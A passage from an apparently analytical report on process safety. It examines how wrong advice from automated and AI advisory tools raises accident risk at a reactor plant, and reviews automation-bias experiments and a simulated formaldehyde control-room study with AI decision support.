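The 0.5 is a guess, though not an outlandish one. The draft annex that Frederickson reproduces lists a failure probability of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person who is. Stress and a mistaken belief are different things, but engineers evidently accept that the same person can be fifty times less reliable in one state than in another. (The next section covers measured rates of following wrong advice.)

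With a working automatic trip, misleading the operator raises the accident frequency from one in 10,000 years to one in 2,000. Without a trip, it raises the frequency from one in 100 years to one in 20. Both are fivefold increases, but the first adds only 0.0004 accidents a year, while the second adds 0.04. Bad advice therefore adds far more accidents at a plant that relies on its operators than at one with a good automatic trip.

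In this example, losing the operator's independence entirely cuts the risk reduction by a factor of 10, because the calculation credited the operator with no more than that. If the analyst had claimed HSE's best case of 100, the loss would be a factor of 100. The modest credit that the standards normally allow for people limits how wrong the result can be.

The error in the last row, where neither the alarm nor the trip can register the hot spot, has no similar limit. A team that checked only the wiring would credit both layers and write down 0.0001, but the true figure under these assumptions is 0.1, a thousand times higher. Missing detection can therefore cause a far larger error than an operator's misplaced trust, and studying the operator's trust would not reveal it.

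The trip's 0.01 also depends on maintenance. HSE notes that where equipment cannot diagnose its own faults, its reliability depends critically on how often the plant tests it. If dangerous hidden faults arise λ times a year and the plant tests every T years, a fault stays hidden for half a test interval on average, so

p ≈ λ × T ÷ 2.

With 0.02 faults a year and annual tests, p is 0.01. If the company decided that its monitoring software justified testing every two years, p would be 0.02, and the first three results in the table would double.

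### How much wrong advice cancels the benefit

So far the tool has only done harm. Suppose the supplier adds a function that diagnoses disturbances and helps the operator respond to alarms with other causes, such as a failed pump. These alarms occur 0.3 times a year, and the function reduces the operator's probability of failure in responding to them from 0.1 to 0.05.

Let d be the frequency of these other demands, p₀ and p₁ the operator's failure probability without and with the tool, and q that of the trip. Let w be the number of times a year that the operator follows dangerous advice, and p_w the probability of missing the alarm afterwards. The accident frequencies are then

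without the tool: d × p₀ × q

with the tool: d × p₁ × q + w × p_w × q.

The two are equal when

w = d × (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p_w = 0.3 × 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.03 a year.

If the operator follows dangerous advice more often than once in about 33 years, the tool does more harm than good, even though it halves the operator's errors on all other occasions. If the operator follows such advice 0.1 times a year, the figure used earlier, accidents would rise from 0.0003 to 0.00065 a year. The break-even rate, about 0.03 a year, is about a third of the lowest failure rate that the standard lets a company claim for an ordinary controller.

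The formula is favourable to the tool in one respect. The trip's failure probability cancels out only if the trip works equally well against wrong advice and against other disturbances. If the wrong advice leads to a hot spot, neither the alarm nor the trip helps, and the break-even rate falls to

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00015 a year,

or once in about 6,700 years. What kind of error the tool makes can thus matter more than how often it makes one.

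This calculation may understate the benefit of a good tool, which may also prevent disturbances. If early warnings of fouling and worn pumps reduced the other demands from 0.3 to 0.2 a year, the break-even rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.04. For a tool that only warns of equipment trouble and never recommends settings, w might be very small, and the benefit could easily outweigh the harm.

A plant can count d in its logs and estimate q from its trip tests, and it normally uses the conventional 0.1 for p₀. As far as published work shows, nobody has measured w, p_w or p₁ for an advisory tool on a working plant, and w is especially hard to measure because the events are so rare. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that w is below 0.03, a company would need about 100 reactor-years without a case, because the chance of seeing none in that time at a rate of 0.03 is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. It would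 also have to use the same version of the model throughout, or show that the retrained versions were no worse.

### What the models of dependence leave out

Engineers have models for failures that occur together, and they might be expected to supply the missing p_w. For equipment the usual one uses the β factor, or share of joint failures. If two similar devices each fail with probability p, both fail together with probability of roughly

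β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

When p is 0.01 and β is 5 per cent, the probability that both barriers fail is 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 it would be if they were independent. A typical case is two pressure sensors that the same dirt can clog.

The model does not fit a misled operator. *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511*, a guide by the consultancy Primatech, gives the standard's definition of common cause failures as failures of different devices that happen at the same time because of a single event, where none is a consequence of another. An operator is not a device, and a missed alarm may well be a consequence of the earlier decision to trust the tool. A team could therefore apply the definition carefully and still not consider the operator.

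Guidance on keeping control and safety systems apart has a similar gap. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), from the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists sensors, valves and other final elements, logic controllers and wiring as things to separate, though it says the list is not complete. It also warns that the same engineers may design, modify and maintain both systems, and recommends separate teams and test procedures. It does not discuss what the operator believes.

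Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at particular tasks, comes closer. One of its oldest and most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. THERP assumes that a person who has failed at one task is more likely to fail at the next. If k is the probability of failing the second task on its own, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then

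probability of failing the second task after failing the first = a + (1 − a) × k.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a fixed value of a. In the reactor example, the first task is to judge the advice, the second is to answer the alarm, and k is 0.1. The following table applies THERP's levels to the earlier assumptions, assuming the trip works. The last column shows how often the operator could follow dangerous advice before doing so cancelled the tool's benefit.

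| Dependence | a | Operator fails after wrong advice | Accidents a year from wrong advice | Break-even rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00010 | 0.15 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.00023 | 0.07 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.00055 | 0.03 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00100 | 0.015 |

The assumed 0.5 corresponds to an a of 0.44, just below THERP's high level. If dangerous advice gets through 0.1 times a year, the tool makes the plant safer if a is below about 0.06 and more dangerous if it is above that. An analyst's choice between THERP's "low" and "moderate" levels can therefore change whether the tool is judged to make the plant safer.

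THERP's values are a weak basis for such a decision. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody documented a technical basis for the values. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from an experiment in which students raised a simulated nuclear reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power. They compared how often a student failed at both of two actions with how often the student failed at the first. For the eight pairs of actions whose figures they list, *a* ranged from about 0.2 to 1. These values would put the operator's failure probability on the example reactor between 0.28 and 1, well past the point where the tool does more harm than good.

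Those estimates are very rough. Each is based on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and Yang and Park took the basic error rate from another method because they could not derive it from their data. Since all eight pairs include at least one double failure, they give no measure of how often dependence is absent. The subjects were students because professional operators made too few errors on this simplified simulator. No software advised them, so even precise values would not measure how a wrong recommendation affects the response to an alarm.

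Their preliminary analysis of what influences dependence may be relevant to advisory tools. Dependence was weaker when the two actions took place in different areas of the display, which might favour giving the tool its own screen. It was stronger when the actions required different kinds of mental work, perhaps because a diagnosis and the action that follows it form one continuous task. An operator who reads a recommendation, changes the feed and then interprets an alarm is arguably doing such a task. But the factors they studied explained only about a third of the variation in dependence.

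THERP's levels can also understate dependence when the operator holds the same mistaken belief during both tasks. Analysts choose a level by asking how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. If the feed change and the alarm are an hour apart and on different screens, these criteria would suggest weak dependence, even though the operator may still believe that the new rate is safe.

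The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance on two later methods. In SPAR-H, as NRC describes it, the analyst calculates the error probability for a task from the conditions under which people perform it, then adjusts that probability for dependence. In the newer IDHEAS-DEP, the analyst considers how one human failure changes the context for the next. The analyst first decides whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For the cases in between, the analyst can add factors that make the second task harder or give more weight to factors already present.

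IDHEAS-DEP fits the misled operator best, because a false belief about the tank is a change in context. But the method starts from a human failure, and an operator who follows a reasonable-looking recommendation may not have committed any failure that an analyst would list. The analyst would have to add "followed the tool" as an event and estimate how strongly it affects the response to the alarm, which requires data from people who received wrong advice.

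## Experiments in which the automated advice was wrong

Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked people to look after a simulated machine with the help of an automated aid that is nearly always right, and then made the aid fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking other information. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice even though available information contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid or alarm gave no warning.

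Most of the experiments described here are more than ten years old. They used conventional automation, and the researchers scripted its errors. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often machine-learning software is wrong.

### A life-support plant with a diagnosis aid

The experiments most similar to control-room work use AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, a master alarm comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator runs the affected part by hand.

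Tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. This lets the researchers record exactly what each participant checks. Participants also have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so they can never give the plant their full attention.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two experiments with this simulation. In the first, 56 engineering students spent a session of four and a half hours learning to diagnose every possible fault by hand and passed a test on it. On the second day, 14 of them worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that named the cause of each fault. For some, it also listed the actions to take, and for others it carried out the actions once the student confirmed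 the diagnosis. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. With so few participants the 43 per cent is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about 29 to 58 per cent), but the gap between the groups is too large to put down to chance. The number of students misled did not differ significantly with how much the aid did for them.

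The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those who worked alone. Over the 19 faults, students with the aid averaged about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each, and students without it about 1.7. The errors that remained with the aid were concentrated on the one occasion when it failed. Whether fewer errors overall would justify that concentration on a plant depends on how dangerous that occasion is.

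In the second experiment, 88 other students used the version that carried out the repair itself. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at both the start and the end of the session. For the other half, only the final diagnosis was wrong. In both groups, the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one.

| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
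| Aid had always been right | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Aid had been wrong once | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single visible failure thus cut the error rate by about three-quarters. The students' stated trust in the aid fell sharply and slowly recovered as the aid went on being right, but they did not check less as it recovered. Those who had seen the early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others.

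In the calculation for the example reactor, the diagnostic tool did more harm than good if the operator followed dangerous advice more than about 0.03 times a year. The tool would reach that rate by issuing one dangerous recommendation about every seven years if operators followed 20 per cent of them, or about every 20 months if they followed 5 per cent. These laboratory percentages should not be applied directly to a real plant, but the comparison shows that an operator's experience with a tool can matter as much as a large improvement in the software.

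The other missing number is the probability that an operator dismisses an alarm after accepting bad advice, which the experiments do not provide. Manzey and colleagues measured whether students accepted the wrong diagnosis, but not how they responded to a new warning afterwards.

The rate of following wrong advice also varied, even on this one simulated plant. In earlier experiments of the same series, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed it. The low rates in the second experiment may partly reflect who took part. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), which describes the same experiment, adds that students first had to pass a 45-minute practical test of their skill at diagnosing faults by hand.

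### When the aid stays silent

In AutoCAMS, the master alarm normally alerts people to a fault they need to diagnose. An operator whose aid gives no signal gets no such alert.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, while also pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss an event or announce one that hadn't happened, but that the gauges and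 the map were always accurate.

There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six other occasions it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, compared with 0.18, or 3 per cent, for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65 per cent, and only one student followed none.

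The students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors. They still let it do their monitoring, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true for the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events, according to Skitka, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. As in AutoCAMS, the aid improved average performance but introduced errors that people would hardly ever have made on their own.

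Researchers who study warning systems call these two ways of depending on an aid compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means taking no precautions when it gives none. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether the two go together. They trained 24 engineering students on AutoCAMS and analysed the results of 23. During training, half of the students saw the aid fail to report two out of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. The other half only heard that such failures might occur.

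In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent did not notice the fault before the plant reached an extreme condition, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen such failures in training. When the aid later failed to report a second fault, the two groups performed about equally well, with 22 and 18 per cent missing it. The first group had apparently learned more from experiencing one real failure than from the warning.

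The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault of the session. By then every student had worked through two faults that the aid failed to report, yet 74 per cent followed the diagnosis. Students who had met silent failures in training were as likely to follow it as the others. They looked at the plant more often while nothing seemed to be wrong (19 clicks a minute instead of 14), but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses in training had the reverse effect. People checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the plant more often in quiet periods.

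These results are fragile because they come from only 23 students, and researchers still disagree about how separate reliance and compliance are. If the pattern holds, operators who have learned to question a tool's recommendations may still assume all is well when it gives no warning. On the example reactor, an operator who once caught a bad feed rate recommendation would not necessarily check the tank more closely during an uneventful hour.

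### Failing to check, and checking without noticing

In the AutoCAMS experiments, people often followed wrong advice because they had not looked at the evidence against it, but they also often followed it after looking at that evidence.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Share of followers who had checked everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
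| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 45% |

The people in the last column are harder to explain, because the readings they opened clearly contradicted the diagnosis and they had been trained to understand those readings. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings. Students who missed it spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, which suggested that they were opening the readings without really checking them.

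The second experiment was partly designed to find out whether students who accepted a wrong diagnosis knew what the readings had shown. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers then asked about the readings. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not report correctly what they had just seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

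Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Results from four people are weak evidence for a new kind of error, but professional pilots have shown something similar. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember expected signals that had not been there.

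If operators miss wrong advice because they do not check it, the plant can make checking easier. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students opened nearly 98 per cent of the necessary readings when two were enough to test a diagnosis. When the test also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect, they completed 91 per cent of the steps. The students whose aid carried out repairs for them were the most likely to skip those interventions.

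A rule that operators must check would do little for someone who already looks without taking anything in. Skitka tested several such measures on the flight task, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference. Telling people that they must verify each prompt, rather than that they could, produced no clear improvement either. People who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did follow fewer wrong prompts, but they still followed 2.6 of six (43 per cent), against 3.8 with ordinary training. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

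A second person did not help with either kind of error. That result is discouraging for control rooms, where a colleague is often supposed to be the safeguard. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and a colleague with nothing else to do might notice more.

Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable, in which case a company could not produce the same effect by issuing an instruction.

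The order in which people see things may matter more. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, published after the similarly titled AutoCAMS study, reports experiments in which people searched images under time pressure.

In the paper subtitled *The impact of time pressure*, the aid offset some of the harm that haste did to people's decisions, but only when its advice arrived after they had made their own assessment. People who have already formed a view have to notice when the advice differs from it. On the example reactor, this would mean having operators write down the remaining cooling before they see the recommended feed rate.

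### Stated reliability and explanations

Suppliers often propose showing operators how confident the software is. Skitka tested a related idea with written scenarios. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. They learned how often each source was right (80 or 90 per cent of the time) and chose whether to shut the reactor down.

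Overall, the students favoured neither the computer nor the gauges, and they followed a source more often when its stated reliability was higher. They also leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially if wrongly keeping the plant running could release radioactivity. There was also no general preference for the computer in scenarios about an aircraft and a car. Skitka concluded that people made errors on the flight task mainly because they did not look at the other instruments, rather than because they looked and preferred the computer.

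This is encouraging for any design that shows the operator conflicting evidence directly. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in a control room, because the students read about the conflict instead of having to discover it, and a shutdown on paper has no consequences. The looking-but-not-seeing cases also show that people can miss evidence even when it is on the screen.

Stated reliability is an average over many cases, whereas a confidence display gives a figure for one recommendation. If people use these figures as the students did, the display will help them when its figure is accurate and mislead them when it isn't. The figure would probably be misleading for the fouled reactor, because the tool's inputs all looked familiar.

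None of the AutoCAMS aids gave reasons for their diagnoses, so those experiments do not show whether explanations help. The false memories suggest that the content of an explanation would matter. A tool that displayed "nitrogen flow normal" as its reason might strengthen the expectation that led three students to misremember the reading. If it also displayed the expected and measured flows side by side, the explanation could expose the error.

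### Students, scripted failures and short training

Practice and expertise do not seem to remove the problem, so results from engineering students with a day or two of practice may still be relevant to experienced control room operators. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The AutoCAMS results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students who had seen the aid fail still missed the next error.

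The AutoCAMS students were also more competent than the objection implies. Nearly all of those who worked without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the 43 per cent. But an operator with twenty years on one plant has a sense of what its readings normally look like, which no student could acquire in two days. In the fouled reactor, that familiarity would make a wide-open cooling valve seem odd. The experiments do not measure how much protection such familiarity gives.

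Another objection is that the aids failed too often to be realistic. On the flight task the aid was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and a plant might soon stop using a tool that unreliable. But rarer failures would not necessarily make people safer. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) attributes overreliance partly to the long period in which a highly reliable aid works properly before its first failure. If this is right, the experiments understate the problem, because a laboratory cannot give people years of good advice.

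The one direct test here does not support that view. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, students who had received 20 correct diagnoses made no more commission errors than those who had received 5. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 3 of 22 made such an error after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 of 22 after 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Twenty diagnoses took about two hours, however, and Manzey and colleagues say that in real work such effects develop over months and years. They find it hard to judge how this affects the size of their results.

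A difference in the task probably matters more for the example reactor. When AutoCAMS gave a wrong diagnosis, an alarm had already sounded, and the students knew that the plant had a fault and that they were supposed to check the diagnosis. The feed-rate tool gives thousands of recommendations during ordinary operation, and nothing indicates which ones to check. The students could also request readings that clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Operators of the example reactor have one such reading for fouling, the valve position, and almost none for the hot spot. Because the students could have caught the wrong diagnoses, their results provide little evidence about errors that the instruments do not reveal.

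The basic pattern has persisted in newer work with conventional aids. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people looking for conflicts between aircraft were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Operators usually can't tell what kind of software produced a recommendation, so there is reason to expect similar behaviour with a machine-learning tool, although its effects may differ.

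Two of the older findings suggest that the effect could be larger with AI advice. Students completed fewer checks as checking took more work, and a paragraph from a language model may contain several claims that an operator would have to verify separately. Seeing the aid fail in one way also did not protect participants against a different kind of failure, and a machine-learning tool may fail in ways that its users never saw in training. These are inferences from experiments with scripted aids, and experiments with AI advice on a simulated formaldehyde plant can test them more directly.

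## Experiments with AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partner organisations built a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some participants worked with an AI system that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. They generally reacted faster than participants without it, but scored lower on one of two measures of situation awareness. The researchers never made the advice wrong on purpose and never removed a critical alarm, so the results mostly show how people use such a system when it works properly.

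### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms an hour of a 30 per cent formaldehyde solution by reacting methanol with air. It has 80 alarms, as well as irrelevant "nuisance" alarms. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe three faults that every participant had to handle, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes each:

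- The pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally flows into the tank as a pump draws methanol out. Without it the pressure falls, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile slow the pump so that the pressure falls less quickly.
- A cooling control fails in the heat recovery section. The operator can't repair it from the control room and calls a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. Until the 18th minute the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while alarms flood in.

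The first two faults are dangerous because low pressure can draw air into the tank, where it forms a flammable mixture with the methanol. If the pressure falls far enough, the tank can implode.

### Four groups and one experiment

A later paper, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), describes the participants most fully. They were 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25. The researchers split them into four equal groups.

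| Group | Filter for non-critical alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare two groups, 23 people without the AI and 25 with it, and these are almost certainly groups 3 and 4. Both papers have performance data from 21 people in each group, and one table in the earlier paper has the labels "G3" and "G4".

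*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) adds eye tracking and further analysis of the same two groups. It gives a total of 47 participants, although its group sizes add up to 48. Its journal version is *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024). All four papers therefore describe one experiment, so a result that appears in several of them has not been replicated.

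### How the system produces its advice

The core of the system is a dynamic influence diagram, which models how likely various conditions are, what decisions the operator can make, and how bad each outcome would be. "Dynamic" means that the model repeats for successive moments, so it can forecast. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it mainly from the physical equations of the process instead of training it on past faults.

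The system first looks for readings that do not fit together. It calculates

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁ and e₂ and …)],

where each e is an observation. A positive result means that the observations occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

Some invented figures show how this leads to a diagnosis. Suppose that the automatic nitrogen control is on 95 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but that both are true only 0.1 per cent of the time. When both occur, the conflict is

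log (0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 3.9.

The system then adds a possible fault to the observations and calculates again. Suppose that the controller has failed 0.1 per cent of the time, and that all three conditions hold 0.09 per cent of the time. The conflict becomes

log (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0009) ≈ −2.9.

The negative result means that a failed controller would explain the odd combination, so the system reports that fault.

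The system then compares actions by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The forecast covers ten one-minute steps. For example, if leaving the control on automatic carried a 20 per cent risk of a million-dollar accident, the expected loss would be $200,000. If manual control cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be $1,000, and the system would recommend manual control.

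An influence diagram of this kind works with ranges, so for the first fault it recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program then picks an exact figure, 5.6. The researchers trained this program by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which earn the highest reward. The reward falls as measurements move away from their targets.

If the exact figure lies outside the recommended range, the screen shows only the range. This keeps an out-of-range figure from the operator, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which of several trained programs supplies the figure.

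The operator sees the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a shortened list of steps, often before any plant alarm sounds. A button blinks whenever the advice changes.

#### Estimating the operator's state

Abbas and colleagues also propose monitoring the operator with a hidden Markov model, which uses a series of observations to estimate a state that nobody can observe directly. The estimate depends on how likely each state is to follow another and how likely each observation is in each state. Here, the model uses process measurements, alarms and the operator's actions on the screen to estimate whether the operator is heading for failure. The software could then offer to take over some of the work.

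No participant received this help, because the researchers fitted the model to the logs afterwards. They report 95.8 per cent accuracy for the third fault but describe no test on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. By the later estimates of Amazu and colleagues, predicting failure for everyone would have been right for roughly 55 to 70 per cent of these two groups.

Such a model might one day detect when an operator is lost. But the logs it was trained on contain no deliberately misled operators, and an operator who calmly carries out a recommendation may look much the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

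### Faster reactions, but not clearly fewer failures

Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the relevant control to manual. For the first fault, response time runs until the last adjustment of the nitrogen flow, and for the second, until the switch to the backup. The table gives averages in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

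| Fault and measure | Without AI | With AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control, reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.01 |
| Pressure control, response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply, reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply, response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.01 |
| Cooling control, reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |

People with the AI reacted much faster to the first two faults. The figures in the table give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in reaction time of 105 to 230 seconds for the first fault and 150 to 255 seconds for the second. Part of the reason is that the AI alerted people before the alarms did, while people without it often had to wait for an alarm. The AI group also had significantly fewer alarms on both faults because they dealt with them earlier.

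The result for the third fault is harder to interpret. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list an average response time of 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it, and treat the shorter time as better. But Amazu and colleagues call this measure "survival time" and define it as the time of the participant's last action before the temperature trend spiked, so a shorter time would be worse. The difference could be due to chance in any case (p = 0.08).

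Speed matters to safety mainly if it prevents failures, and there is little evidence on whether it did. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in failure rates between groups 3 and 4 on any fault. On the first two faults, failure meant that the pressure had not recovered or the plant had shut down, and on the third, that the reactor had reached its highest temperature alarm. But the consequences of the second fault were significantly milder with the AI. The experiment was too small to settle the question. With 21 people in each group, a fall in the true failure rate from 65 to 40 per cent would produce a significant result less than half the time.

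Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the third fault.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no added support | 22% | 31% |
| 2: alarm filter | 52% | 38% |
| 3: alarm filter and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: alarm filter, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression gives the four groups a single coefficient, as if they were steps on one scale. This pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4, so the smooth improvement in the last column comes partly from the method. The Bayesian network allows estimates to rise and fall from group to group, and it puts the AI group below both groups 2 and 3. Neither model's estimates come with margins of error.

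The direct comparison between groups 1 and 2 is more informative. Filtering out non-critical alarms significantly reduced failures on the third fault, which was the hardest (p = 0.034). However, this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and a few of those would look significant by chance. Even so, the evidence that a simple alarm filter helps with this fault is somewhat better than the evidence that the AI does.

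The AI may have done poorly there because its advice was hard to carry out. The journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, shows that the best response required constant, abrupt changes to the cooling, which participants had to make by hand during an alarm flood. Abbas and colleagues suggest that software could make the changes once the operator agrees. That might well work better, but the software would no longer be an advisory tool.

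### Workload and situation awareness

The papers present the main result as a trade-off in which the AI improves performance and lowers workload but somewhat reduces situation awareness. The evidence for lower workload is weak. Participants rated their workload on the six scales of a standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, and the overall score was about the same in both groups (p = 0.59). Only frustration was lower with the AI. If the six scales were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in four. Heart rates were also lower with the AI, but the difference was only borderline significant, with 14 people in one group and 17 in the other.

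The researchers measured situation awareness with SART, a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness after a run, and SPAM, in which experimenters interrupt people with questions during the run. In this study, the SPAM questions were about monitoring, planning and intervention.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten SART items. On SPAM, the AI group scored significantly lower overall and on both monitoring and intervention, but the difference in planning was not significant. Abbas and colleagues mention an increase in awareness in their abstract, but they report lower awareness with the AI in their results and discussion.

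Mietkiewicz and colleagues think that people came to rely too much on the AI, and that people who work through ordinary procedures take longer but understand the situation better. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures.

Other results fit less well with dependence as the cause of the drop, and the data do not establish that it was. The AI group did not open significantly fewer displays of the plant on any fault, so they had not obviously stopped looking at the process. Within the AI group, people who kept closer to the recommended values tended to have higher SPAM scores, the opposite of what one would expect if dependence were the cause. That result is shaky, because Abbas and colleagues picked out correlations stronger than 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 among 25 people is compatible with a true value near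 zero. Attentive people may also be more likely both to keep close to the recommended values and to get higher SPAM scores.

It is also unclear how much the AI group's lower SPAM scores matter. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaires to their logistic regression, SART was the strongest predictor of failure, and SPAM did not improve the prediction enough to be included. But people fill in SART after the run, and someone who has just watched a reactor overheat will probably rate their awareness as poor.

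The drop in awareness is still worth taking seriously. The advice in this experiment was generally sound and the alarms worked, so participants could recover the plant without understanding it very well, and low awareness may have done little harm. In the example reactor, neither the alarm nor the trip responds to the hot spot, so the operator's understanding of the tank is nearly the only safeguard before the relief valve. An operator whose understanding had declined while the advice was good would have no warning that it was now needed.

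Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the AI when there is too little time for ordinary procedures, and following the procedures otherwise. This would give operators regular practice in understanding the plant. The recommendation only partly fits their results, because the AI helped least with the third fault, which put people under the greatest pressure.

### No deliberately wrong advice and no missing alarm

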